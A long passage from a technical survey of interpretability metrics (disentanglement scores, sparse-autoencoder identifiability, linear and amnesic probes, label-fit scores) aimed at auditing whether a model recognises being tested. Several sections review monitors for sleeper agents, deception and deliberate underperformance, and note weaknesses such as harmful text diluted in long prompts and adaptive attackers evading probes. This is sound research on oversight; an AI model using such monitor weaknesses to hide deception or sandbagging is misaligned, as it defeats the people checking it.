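Correlation can raise the MCC of a bad representation, but it can also lower the MIG of a good one. With five or more factors, MIG fell from about 0.8 to 0.2 as ρ rose from 0 to 0.99, even though each feature was a perfect copy of one factor. DCI disentanglement was steadier, but with ten factors it was near zero for almost any linear mix, so it did not distinguish a moderate mix from a useless representation.

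Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated factors because it hardly changed. But linear R² gives a perfect score to any invertible linear mix of the factors, so it is stable here partly because it does not test whether the factors are separate.

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, show the problem with using R² to check separation. They trained a network to represent one factor, Z₁, using data in which Z₁ was causally related to Z₂ and Z₃. They compared the resulting representation with an undertrained version and with a copy they had spoiled by mixing in Z₂ and Z₃.

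| Representation | R² for Z₁ | R² for Z₂ | R² for Z₃ | Average errors in three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Undertrained | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| Deliberately mixed | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 2.00 |

The fully trained representation predicts Z₂ and Z₃ well only because Z₁ predicts them. The deliberately mixed one predicts them worse, so anyone who took low R² on the other factors as a sign of purity would prefer the mixed representation. The last column is T-MEX, the score proposed by Yao and colleagues. For each factor, it tests whether the representation still depends on that factor once the others are known, then counts the results that differ from those expected of a clean representation. It ranks the three representations correctly, but it too requires the true factors.

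For a linear mix of two related factors, the formula above gives an MCC of 1 only in the limit of perfect correlation. Yao and colleagues therefore overstate the score when they write that it reaches 1 for such a mix.

### Dropped factors

Joshi and colleagues started with a representation that held perfect copies of ten factors and removed the factors one at a time. MCC stayed at 1.0 even when only one factor was left, because their version averages over matched pairs and a missing factor has no pair. R² fell in proportion, to about 0.5 with five factors left. Dividing the MCC total by the original number of factors, rather than the number of pairs, would fix MCC and also give 0.5 with five left.

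A representation can omit a factor without losing information if the other factors determine it. When one factor was the cube of another, R² correctly stayed near 1 after the redundant one was removed. When a factor depended on two others together, as voltage depends on current and resistance, R² fell as if information had been lost, and no other score in the study detected that kind of redundancy either.

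The paper contradicts itself about DCI disentanglement. According to its main text, the score declines steadily as independent factors go missing, but its appendix explains the same experiment with a proof concluding that the score tends to 1. MCC stays at 1 in both the derivation and the reported results.

Both claims about DCI can be right, depending on the predictor used to compute it. A lasso can give every feature a weight of zero for a factor it cannot predict. The missing factor then adds nothing to the table of importances, and the score stays at 1, as in the proof. Locatello and colleagues instead fit boosted trees to each factor separately, with standard software that scales each factor's importances to add up to 1, even if the trees have learned only noise. Each missing factor then spreads a full unit of importance over features unrelated to it, which makes those features look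 less specific to a single factor.

If *m* of *d* factors remain and the spread is even, DCI's formula reduces to (m/d) log_d m. With five of ten factors left, this gives 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35, which fits a steady decline. Joshi and colleagues mention a lasso in one place and a nonlinear predictor in others, and the conflict probably comes from that inconsistency.

### More features than factors

The worked example in the previous section showed how duplicated codes affect DCI and MIG. Joshi and colleagues tested surplus features more broadly, with five independent factors and up to ten times as many features. Rescaled exact duplicates caused no trouble for their main scores, but three other arrangements did.

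In one of them, each factor had its own group of features, and no single feature was enough to recover it. Groups of two used a sine and a cosine. For larger groups, the researchers divided the factor's range into bands and gave each band a feature, so exactly one feature in the group was active at a time. The factors were fully recoverable and no feature mixed factors, yet MCC fell from about 0.85 with two features per factor to 0.65 with ten. MCC matches each factor with only one feature, which captures less of the factor as the group grows. DCI disentanglement correctly stayed near 1. This case resembles an SAE that has learned one feature for each decade instead of a single feature for the date.

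DCI failed when every feature was a linear mix of all the factors. Its disentanglement score rose from about 0.42 when there were 1.5 times as many features as factors to about 0.80 when there were ten times as many, even though the features were just as thoroughly mixed. A likely reason is that a larger set of random mixes contains a few that happen to lie close to a single factor, and the predictor assigns most of the importance to those.

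R² fell sharply in the remaining case, where some features were nonlinear copies of single factors and others were nonlinear functions of several factors. Joshi and colleagues conclude that no single score is reliable when a representation has more features than factors. They advise using several scores, along with a comparison representation that has as many features as factors.

When there are more features than factors, *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of simulated scenes, keeps only the features that best match the factors and computes MCC on those. A dictionary with five clean features and 4,091 useless ones could get a perfect score. That is acceptable if the auditor wants to use those five, but the score doesn't measure the rest of the dictionary. Selecting the best matches from a large pool is also a problem when the pool contains only noise, because some features can match the factors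 by chance.

### Pure noise

For the last test, Joshi and colleagues replaced the features with random numbers unrelated to the factors. R² stayed near zero because it is measured on samples not used for the fit. DCI disentanglement rose moderately when samples were scarce, and MCC rose a lot.

The size of the effect on MCC is easy to derive. If a feature is unrelated to a factor, their correlation over *n* samples averages zero, but it varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. The probability that it exceeds some value *t* in size is roughly exp(−nt²/2). Among *m* features, the expected number beyond *t* is then about m·exp(−nt²/2). This number reaches one when nt²/2 = log m, so the best match for a factor has a correlation of about

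t = √(2 log m / n)

with the natural logarithm. If there are many more features than factors, each factor can have its own best match, and the average over factors is about the same. The number of factors hardly matters.

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 numbers in its activations at each layer. With *m* = 4,096 and *n* = 500, log *m* is 8.32 and the formula gives √(16.64/500), or about 0.18. An MCC of 0.2 on such a test is therefore barely better than chance, but this kind of chance doesn't explain an MCC of 0.8.

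That seems to conflict with the MCC of 0.83 that Joshi and colleagues report for pure noise when there are half as many features as samples and as many features as factors. They conclude that MCC is unreliable once the ratio of features to samples, *m*/*n*, reaches 0.1. But the formula's value does not depend on this ratio alone. At a ratio of 0.5, the formula gives 0.48 for 10 features and 20 samples, but only 0.05 for 4,096 features and 8,192 samples.

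The paper sets its measured scores beside values of the formula for four ratios. All four values fit ten features, which gives the sample sizes in the second column:

| *m*/*n* | Samples, if *m* = 10 | Formula | Reported MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.21 | about 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 0.30 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.48 | about 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 0.68 | about 0.95 |

Gaussian noise with ten features and 20 samples can't produce an average MCC of 0.83. MCC is never higher than the average of each factor's best match, and that average is a little above 0.4 for noise of this size, calculated from the exact distribution. Other sizes with the same ratio of features to samples also fall short, since two features and four samples give at most 0.67 and larger cases give less.

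Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap partly to heavy tails in small samples. But a sample correlation cannot exceed 1, and its tails are lighter than a Gaussian's. With ten features, a noise score of 0.83 would require about five samples, so the reported figure may come from fewer samples than the ratio implies. That figure should not serve as a baseline for other tests. They recommend computing every score on a random representation with the same numbers of features, factors and samples, which is sound advice and avoids the problem.

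### What carries over to sparse autoencoders

An SAE trained on a language model meets several of these conditions. Concepts in text are correlated. The designer chooses the number of features, but nobody knows the number of concepts, so there may be far too many features or far too few. Because the true factors are unknown, an auditor can compute MCC, R² or DCI only against concepts that someone has labelled.

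The noise formula can also give too low a score for SAEs, because it assumes that correlations are roughly Gaussian, but most SAE features are almost always zero. Suppose five of 500 passages contain a concept, and a feature is active on a single random passage. There is a 1% chance that this passage is one of the five, in which case the correlation is about 0.45. With 300 such features, there is a 95% chance that at least one reaches this correlation. The noise score for this concept is then about 0.45, rather than the 0.18 the formula gives, which is a good reason to measure it with random features instead.

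When the ground truth is unknown, researchers often compare training runs with each other. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) describes the usual method as computing MCC between representations learned from different random starts. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) use the same idea to define an SAE as nearly identifiable if independent runs give nearly the same feature directions and nearly the same activations on each input, apart from order and sign.

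Agreement between runs is necessary, since two runs that find different features cannot both have found the true ones, but it isn't sufficient. If two concepts nearly always occur together, using one feature for both incurs a lower sparsity penalty than using two, so every run may learn the same mixed feature.

Two SAE training runs can also learn similar feature directions but activate different features on the same input. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 features on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, and paired the features of different runs. For a standard SAE that keeps the *k* largest entries, the paired directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means identical. But of the features active on an input in either run, only about 40% were active in both. They also proved that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the activations equally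 well while activating different features. An auditor who checks only that a direction reappears in a second run has not shown that the feature would be active on the same passages.

Recovery of the true features also depends on conditions that language may not meet. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives full recovery for features that are extremely sparse and do not overlap. It suggests that these requirements partly explain why specialised features tend to absorb general ones. A feature for tests might then stay inactive on coding tests because a narrower feature activates instead, which would lower its sensitivity. Positively correlated concepts overlap more than chance, so an SAE is less likely to succeed on the same data that inflate MCC.

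Joshi and colleagues constructed their representations rather than training networks to produce them. This separates faults in the scores from faults in training, but it doesn't show how often the problem cases arise in trained networks. They also leave out discrete factors, which matters for auditing because a concept such as "being tested" is usually either present or absent. The comparison by Yao and colleagues, in which two of the three representations came straight from training, is some evidence that the problem with correlated factors also occurs in trained networks.

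Work by Nelson and colleagues suggests that results on constructed data may not carry over to real models. They designed an SAE with a more powerful encoder and tested it on artificial activations made from 4,096 known directions. When the directions were drawn independently at random, two runs agreed on 99.7% of the active features. On Pythia-160M, runs of the same design agreed on only 37.5%, slightly less than runs of the standard SAE, even though the new design reconstructed the activations better.

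## Probes: what can be read from a model and what the model uses

Unlike a disentanglement score, a probe needs only labelled examples of one concept, so researchers can use it on any model whose activations they can record. It is harder to find out whether the model uses what the probe reads.

### How a linear probe works

To build a probe for "being tested", a researcher collects passages and labels each one 1 if it is a test and 0 if it isn't. The researcher runs the model on them and saves the activations *x* from one layer, often averaged over the tokens of the passage. A linear probe converts these numbers into a probability:

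p = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), where t = w·x + b

Here *w* has one weight for each entry of *x*, and *w·x* is the sum of the entries multiplied by their weights. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to minimize the cross-entropy, which is the average over all the passages of −log *p* for the tests and −log(1 − *p*) for the others. The language model stays fixed. The researcher then measures how well the probe classifies new passages.

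The usual measures are accuracy and AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5. Accuracy should be compared with the score from always giving the most common answer, because if 90% of the passages are not tests, a probe that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time.

High accuracy on new passages shows that some weighted sum of the activations separates the two groups. It doesn't show which difference between the groups the probe has found. If most of the tests are multiple-choice questions, a probe for the format will do well. Low accuracy is also ambiguous, since the model may store the concept in a form that no weighted sum can recover. (Probes that may use only a few SAE features also serve as a benchmark for SAEs.)

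### Random labels as a control

A powerful probe might learn the task from its training examples and rely little on how the model organises information. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. Probe selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. It is unrelated to steering selectivity, which concerns the side effects of an intervention.

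| Probe | Real task | Control task | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the largest could have got much of its accuracy from memorising. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's first two layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps with both tasks.

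Critics objected to how the control task works. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best strategy there is to memorise each word's tag. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe reached 74.5% on a control task, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real task. It would have ranked as the worst probe in the study by selectivity, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't help a probe learn random labels. The objection seems right, because a lookup table is easy to learn from activations that clearly identify each word.

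*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed instead measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. Labels that follow a regular pattern take far fewer bits than labels that must be memorised. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, cites a case in which accuracy differed little between the real task (97.5%) and the control (91.9%), but the description lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits.

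Researchers still use control tasks, now often to rule out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would let the model recover the answer. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 main probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC on one model and 0.26 on another. An auditor checking a probe for "being tested" could similarly shuffle labels among passages of the same format.

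### Removing the information

A control task can rule out memorisation, but it can't show whether later layers use what the probe found. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing the information and observing the model's behaviour. They trained a linear probe for a property and subtracted the part of the activations that lies along the probe's direction:

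x′ = x − (w·x/‖w‖²)w

They then trained a new probe on what remained, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common answer. They passed the edited activations to the rest of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Deleting many directions harms the model regardless of what those directions contain, so as a control they also deleted the same number of random directions.

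| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

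In the last row, a probe could find the start of a phrase much better than chance, but removing that information did not hurt word prediction at all. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it.

Their evidence on grammatical relations is weaker than they claim. Removing this property meant deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random directions was nearly as destructive. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, as happens in its training, both deletions left it with the same accuracy, 4.67%.

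Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance across the six properties they tested. This finding depends on using raw accuracy. If we first subtract the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, the rank correlation with the loss in word prediction is 0.77. Six properties are too few to establish either result, so the result for phrase boundaries is better evidence than the correlation.

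### A two-unit example

A probe can also give weight to parts of the activations that contain nothing about the concept. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained this for brain recordings, and their simplest case carries over directly to neural networks:

unit 1 = concept + noise
unit 2 = the same noise

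The best probe computes unit 1 − unit 2, which cancels the noise and leaves the concept. Its weights are 1 and −1, so it weights unit 2 as heavily as unit 1, even though unit 2 contains no trace of the concept.

Now suppose that the model reads unit 1 alone and answers "yes" when it is positive. Let the concept be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the noise be Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2. The table shows how often the probe and the model are right about the concept.

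| Change to the activations | Probe | Model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 69% |
| Set unit 2 to zero | 69% | 69% |
| Set unit 1 to zero | 50% | 50% |
| Remove the probe's direction | 50% | 60% |

Setting unit 2 to zero makes the probe less accurate but doesn't change any of the model's answers. Someone who assumed that the probe's weights show what the model uses would be wrong about half of them.

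The last row shows why amnesic probing needs several rounds. Removing the direction (1, −1) replaces both units with their average, which is the noise plus half of the concept. The original probe now reads zero, but the model can still get some of the concept from unit 1. A second probe would find that remainder, but removing that probe's direction too would set both units to zero, deleting the noise along with the concept.

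Moving the activations along the probe's direction still affects the model, because it changes unit 1. A direction can therefore be causal even when some of its components have no effect.

In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, the unit without the concept gets twice the weight of the unit with it. To correct for this, they convert the weights into a pattern that shows where the signal is present. For a single concept, this means computing each unit's covariance with the probe's output. In the two-unit example, the covariance is 1 for unit 1 and 0 for unit 2, which correctly shows that the concept is present only in unit 1. The pattern doesn't show whether the model uses unit 1.

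### A truth probe on Gemma-2-9B

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in a real model, Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They instructed it to answer factual statements deceptively with "True" or "False", and fitted a probe that predicted whether each statement was true with an AUROC of 0.98. They then split the activations into 16,384 features with an SAE and ranked the features in two ways.

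The first ranking used alignment, |*w·dᵢ*|, which measures how closely the direction *dᵢ* of feature *i* matches the probe's weights. The second used sensitivity, which measures how much a small change in the feature's activity would change the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The top 100 features in each ranking included only 12 in common, and the overlap stayed between 11% and 14% for lists of 16 to 200 features. This is far above chance, which would give fewer than one shared feature in 100, but most of the features best aligned with the probe were not among those the answer was most sensitive to.

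Ablation supported the distinction. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that were high only in the probe's ranking flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips did not come from a general breakdown.

The 27% is the largest of these effects, and the contrast was smaller on new data. The researchers ranked features on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half. Ablating shared features flipped 12.2% of answers. Ablating probe-only features flipped 8.5%, compared with 1.0% for random features, so probe-only features were much more than noise.

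A further comparison, with 16 features in each set, narrows what the experiment shows:

| How the features were chosen | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment combined with activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment alone | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Sensitivity alone | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Alignment ignores how active a feature is. A feature contributes its activity times *w·dᵢ* to the probe's reading, so a perfectly aligned feature that is never active contributes nothing. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, they found a set of features that changed both the probe's reading and the model's answers more than any other set. Removing the probe's whole direction also flipped 18.1% of answers. The probe had therefore found something the model uses, but comparing directions failed to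 identify the features responsible. Tiwari and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves, though their title suggests a broader one. For an auditor, the fact that a feature is closely aligned with a deception probe is poor evidence that the model relies on that feature.

It is also unclear what the shared features represent. In a test on 800 statements, ablating these features turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way. But the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so the rates differ less than the counts. Ablation flipped 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones. The features may promote the answer "True" rather than represent whether a statement is true. Nearly all of the evidence comes from one model, one layer, one SAE and one task, and Tiwari and colleagues don't claim to have found a general mechanism for deception.

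### How regularisation changes a probe

Tiwari and colleagues left a second probe out of their main analysis because its most important features depended on an arbitrary setting, the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at every strength they tried, but the most heavily penalised probe shared only about four of its top 30 features with the unpenalised one. Two probes can therefore have similar training accuracy but differ greatly in which features they rank as most important.

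Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why this happens for probes that predict a number. They describe the activations along principal components, which are uncorrelated directions in the data. With *n* examples and penalty λ, the weight on each component is

weight = covariance with the target / (variance of the component + λ/n)

Without a penalty (λ = 0), a component that hardly varies can get a large weight from a tiny accidental covariance. Suppose the target has a standard deviation of 1 and there are 10,000 examples. A component with a standard deviation of 10 and a real correlation of 0.5 has a covariance of 5 and a variance of 100, so its weight is 0.05. An unrelated component with a standard deviation of 0.01 will typically have a chance covariance of about 0.0001. Its variance is also 0.0001, so its weight is about 1, which is 20 times the weight of the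 real signal. Setting λ/*n* to 0.01 lowers the unrelated component's weight to about 0.01 and leaves the real signal's weight almost unchanged.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with the birth years of 8,000 people. They copied the activations' component along the probe's direction from one person to another, and checked whether the model's predicted decade moved towards the first person's. The unpenalized probe had by far the lowest error on its training data, but the error after copying along its direction was 13.7, the same as without intervention. The best penalized probe cut this to 7.1, and a direction trained directly on the results of interventions cut it to 6.4. Some of this difference is built into the test, because copying a component that hardly varies between people barely changes the activations.

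On Llama, testing on new data showed that the unpenalized probe was bad, since its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38 while the penalized probe's stayed at about 0.28. The same kind of test missed the problem on a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, where the unpenalized probe's error on held-out data was about a tenth of the penalized probe's, but steering with it had almost no effect. Testing a probe on new data therefore can't replace an intervention.

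Regularisation is not a guarantee either. Emneby and colleagues tried several penalties and kept the one with the best intervention results, and on Llama, a penalty that was too strong made the results worse again. In addition, their theory covers probes that predict a continuous quantity, whereas a probe for "being tested" predicts a category.

### Why a failed intervention does not prove disuse

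In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) report the most extreme gap between a probe and an intervention. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five examples of a simple task, such as putting a word in capitals, followed by a new word. A probe on the last token of the examples picked the right task out of eight with 100% accuracy in the layers they report. They then replaced the activation at that token with the average activation from a different task. If the model took its task from there, it should have switched tasks, but it never did, whichever of the 28 layers they changed. Setting the activation to zero in a middle layer didn't lower the model's accuracy either.

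Cheng and Zhang's next experiment shows that the model does use the information. When they replaced the activations at all the example tokens at once, in layer 8, a model that had seen examples of repeating a word put the new word in capitals 96% of the time. The information was present at many positions, so in the previous experiment the untouched copies were enough to keep the model on its original task.

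The 96% overstates how general this result is. It comes from one of the best of 56 pairs of tasks, and the average over all pairs was 16.7% when the researchers replaced only the example answers. Adding a full stop to the capitalised answer reduced transfer to zero, so the activations may carry the format of the answer rather than the task. The paper also contradicts itself on one of its controls. Its text reports no transfer when the replacement activations were in shuffled positions, but its results list 55% for a pair that reached 95% with the correct positions. Even so, a single pair is enough to show that an intervention can fail at one position and succeed at many.

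A model may also keep backup copies of information in other layers. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed a direction that separates text from images in Emu3, a model trained on both. Removing it from early layers reduced accuracy on much the same tasks as removing it from late layers, which they take as a sign of redundant copies. However, a backup would have limited the damage from removing one copy, so a single pathway through both groups of layers would explain the result at least as well.

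In two other models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, Zhang and colleagues found that probes could read spatial information from the image-understanding pathway, but they could not remove it without damaging the models' other abilities. The intervention failed because it could not isolate the information, which is a different problem from redundancy. The result therefore does not show whether the models use that information for spatial reasoning.

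To argue that a model does not use a concept, an auditor would have to remove it at every position and layer where it could matter, confirm that new probes can't recover it, and show that the model's behaviour hardly changes. Removing one SAE feature at one token is not nearly enough.

### What a probe can do without causal evidence

A monitor only has to detect a problem, so it can rely on information that the model ignores. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on "sleeper agents", models that researchers train to behave badly when a trigger appears, such as a particular year. The detector used a single direction, the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. It separated triggered from normal inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. But the two groups were so far apart that many directions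 would have separated them, so this success is weak evidence that the direction means "danger".

Google DeepMind uses probes to detect requests to Gemini for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best probe performed about as well as a language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to a language model gave a lower error than either alone, though the error bars were wide.

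These probes had trouble with inputs unlike their training data. Earlier designs that Kramár and colleagues trained on short prompts failed on long ones, partly because averaging over thousands of tokens dilutes a short harmful passage. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead helped with long prompts, but the new methods did not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

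Deception probes can lose even more accuracy on new data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on three other kinds of deception:

| Test data | AUROC of the role-playing probe | AUROC of a probe trained on the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Denying insider trading when asked | 0.874 | 0.936 |
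| Hiding insider trading in a report | 0.706 | 0.950 |
| Deliberately underperforming | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The activations contained the information in every case, since a probe trained on the right domain could recover it. The role-playing probe relied on directions that worked only for role-playing and seemed to reflect surface features of the scenarios.

Yoo and Skapars then asked a language model to describe 100 principal components of the role-playing data and judge which expressed a general form of deception. Restricting the probe to the 19 best-rated components raised its score from 0.706 to 0.881 on the insider-trading reports, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance. This is a useful example of written descriptions improving a probe, although it covers one model and one source of training data.

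A direction that the model uses might also make a more durable monitor than one that only correlates with deception in the training data, because the model could not stop using it without changing its behaviour. Yoo and Skapars didn't test this, since they never ablated the components that transferred. Until someone does, the best evidence for a monitor is its error rate on the kind of data it will face. A low error rate can justify using the probe to choose transcripts for closer reading, but not the claim that a model behaved well because it knew it was being tested.

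## Scores for how well a label fits a feature

Researchers use a probe to look for a chosen concept in the activations, whereas they use a label score to measure how well a label fits a feature they have already found. They compute the score either from passages that people have marked for the concept or from the judgements of a language model.

### Comparing activity with a concept

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 passages, and 100 of them contain the concept in a feature's label. The feature is active on 50 passages, of which 48 contain the concept.

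| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 48 | 2 |
| Feature inactive | 52 | 9,898 |

Concept-alignment scores combine these four counts in different ways. Precision is the share of passages activating the feature that contain the concept, 48/50 or 0.96. Sensitivity is the share of passages containing the concept that activate the feature, 48/100 or 0.48. Accuracy is the share of all passages on which activity and concept agree, (48 + 9,898)/10,000 or 0.995, which is only slightly above the 0.99 that a feature would score if it were never active.

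Overlap, also called intersection over union, ignores the 9,898 passages that have neither activity nor concept. So does F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity:

overlap = 48/(48 + 2 + 52) = 0.47

F1 = (2 × 48)/(50 + 100) = 0.64

F1 always equals 2 × overlap/(1 + overlap), so the two scores rank any set of labels in the same order.

Unlike these scores, correlation doesn't need a threshold above which the feature counts as active, because it can use the strength of the activity directly. If the feature is treated as either on or off, the correlation in this example is 0.68. For a rare concept, this on-or-off correlation is close to the square root of precision times sensitivity.

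The area under the curve, or AUC, is the AUROC already used for probes. Its value depends on which quantity is used to predict the other. It is 0.98 when the concept is used to predict activity, but 0.74 when activity is used to predict the concept, because the feature is inactive on half of the concept passages and those tie with ordinary ones. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) lists published methods of both kinds, so readers need to know the direction to interpret an AUC.

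### Scores run by a language model

Nobody has 10,000 marked passages for each of a million features, so a language model usually decides whether a passage fits the label. There are four common ways to set this up:

| Score | What the language model receives | What it returns | What the researcher computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The label and a passage | A predicted activity for every token | Correlation with the real activity |
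| Detection | The label and some passages | Whether each passage activates the feature | Accuracy or AUC |
| Fuzzing | The label and passages with some tokens marked | Whether the marks are on the right tokens | Accuracy or AUC |
| Purity | The label and some passages | A rating of 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly each expresses the concept | Average precision |

To measure purity, Puri and colleagues discard the passages rated 1 and rank the rest by how strongly they activate the feature, strongest first. At each passage that contains the concept, they calculate the share of passages up to that point that contain it. The purity score is the average of these shares, and it is low if unrelated passages also activate the feature strongly.

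Simulation is the oldest of the four methods and the most expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would cost about $590 with detection, $680 with fuzzing and $3,600 with the cheaper form of simulation. Despite its higher cost, simulation agreed with human raters less closely than fuzzing did, and about as closely as detection. When the raters judged how well 81 labels described particular passages, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection.

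Disagreement between the scores can be informative. For example, a feature might be active on the word "test" only in exam instructions but have the label "the word 'test'". The label picks out the right token, so it can score well on fuzzing. It will score worse on detection, because many passages about blood tests or test drives fit the label without activating the feature. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both scores for this reason.

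Simulation and purity scores can also disagree. Puri and colleagues took the 10% of published descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that had the best simulation scores. These descriptions scored only slightly above average on the other input-based measures and below average on purity. A neuron whose description has a high simulation score may therefore still respond to several unrelated things.

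### How the choice of passages hides silent cases

A common form of detection, used for instance by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compares a feature's most strongly activating passages with random inactive ones. (They also found that label scores vary more with choices of this kind than with the design of the SAE.)

In the worked example, such a test might use the 50 active passages and 50 random inactive ones. Only 52 of the 9,950 inactive passages contain the concept, so there is a 77% chance that the sample includes none of those 52. The right-hand column shows the scores in that case, assuming the language model judges every passage correctly.

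| Score | All 10,000 passages | 50 active and 50 random inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Sensitivity | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 0.995 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Overlap | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Correlation | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| AUC, activity predicting concept | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Purity | 0.47 | 0.96 |

Every score on the right is near the top, including F1 and overlap, which did show the problem on the full set. A better formula does not help if the sample contains no silent cases. Even if the auditor corrected for the sampling by counting each inactive passage 199 times, the estimated number of silent cases would still be zero. The sample would need about 1,900 inactive passages to include even ten silent cases on average.

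Purely random passages cause the opposite problem. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. A random sample will probably contain neither. The label "Socrates" then gets a perfect score despite omitting Los Angeles, because the feature is inactive on every passage, as the label implies.

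Their alternative, DAME, gives the language model three passages with low, medium and high activity and has it rank them using only the label. Guessing gets the full order right one time in six. Zhang and Wang tested DAME on 80 artificial features by writing incorrect labels that swapped high and medium activity. DAME gave the correct label a higher score for all 80 features, while metrics based on whether a feature is active did so for at most 22. This makes DAME better for judging labels that describe how strongly a feature activates. But it still selects passages by activity rather than by concept, so it is unlikely to include many silent cases.

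Zhang and Wang also used DAME to check whether important features had bad labels despite a good average score. Across more than 600 SAEs, the quarter of features that contributed most to total activity scored 61.8%, and the rest scored 64.1%. The difference is small, but an auditor would prefer the features that contribute most to have the better labels.

### The missing-label and extra-label tests

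Some scores fail to detect a bad label even when they are computed on every passage. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by introducing errors into correct concept marks.

A sound score should fall in both the missing-label test and the extra-label test. The missing-label test removes the marks from a random half of the passages that contain the concept. This imitates a label that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that is active on all cats. The extra-label test adds marks to random other passages until the number of marks has doubled. This imitates a label that is too broad, such as "animals" for a neuron that is active only on dogs.

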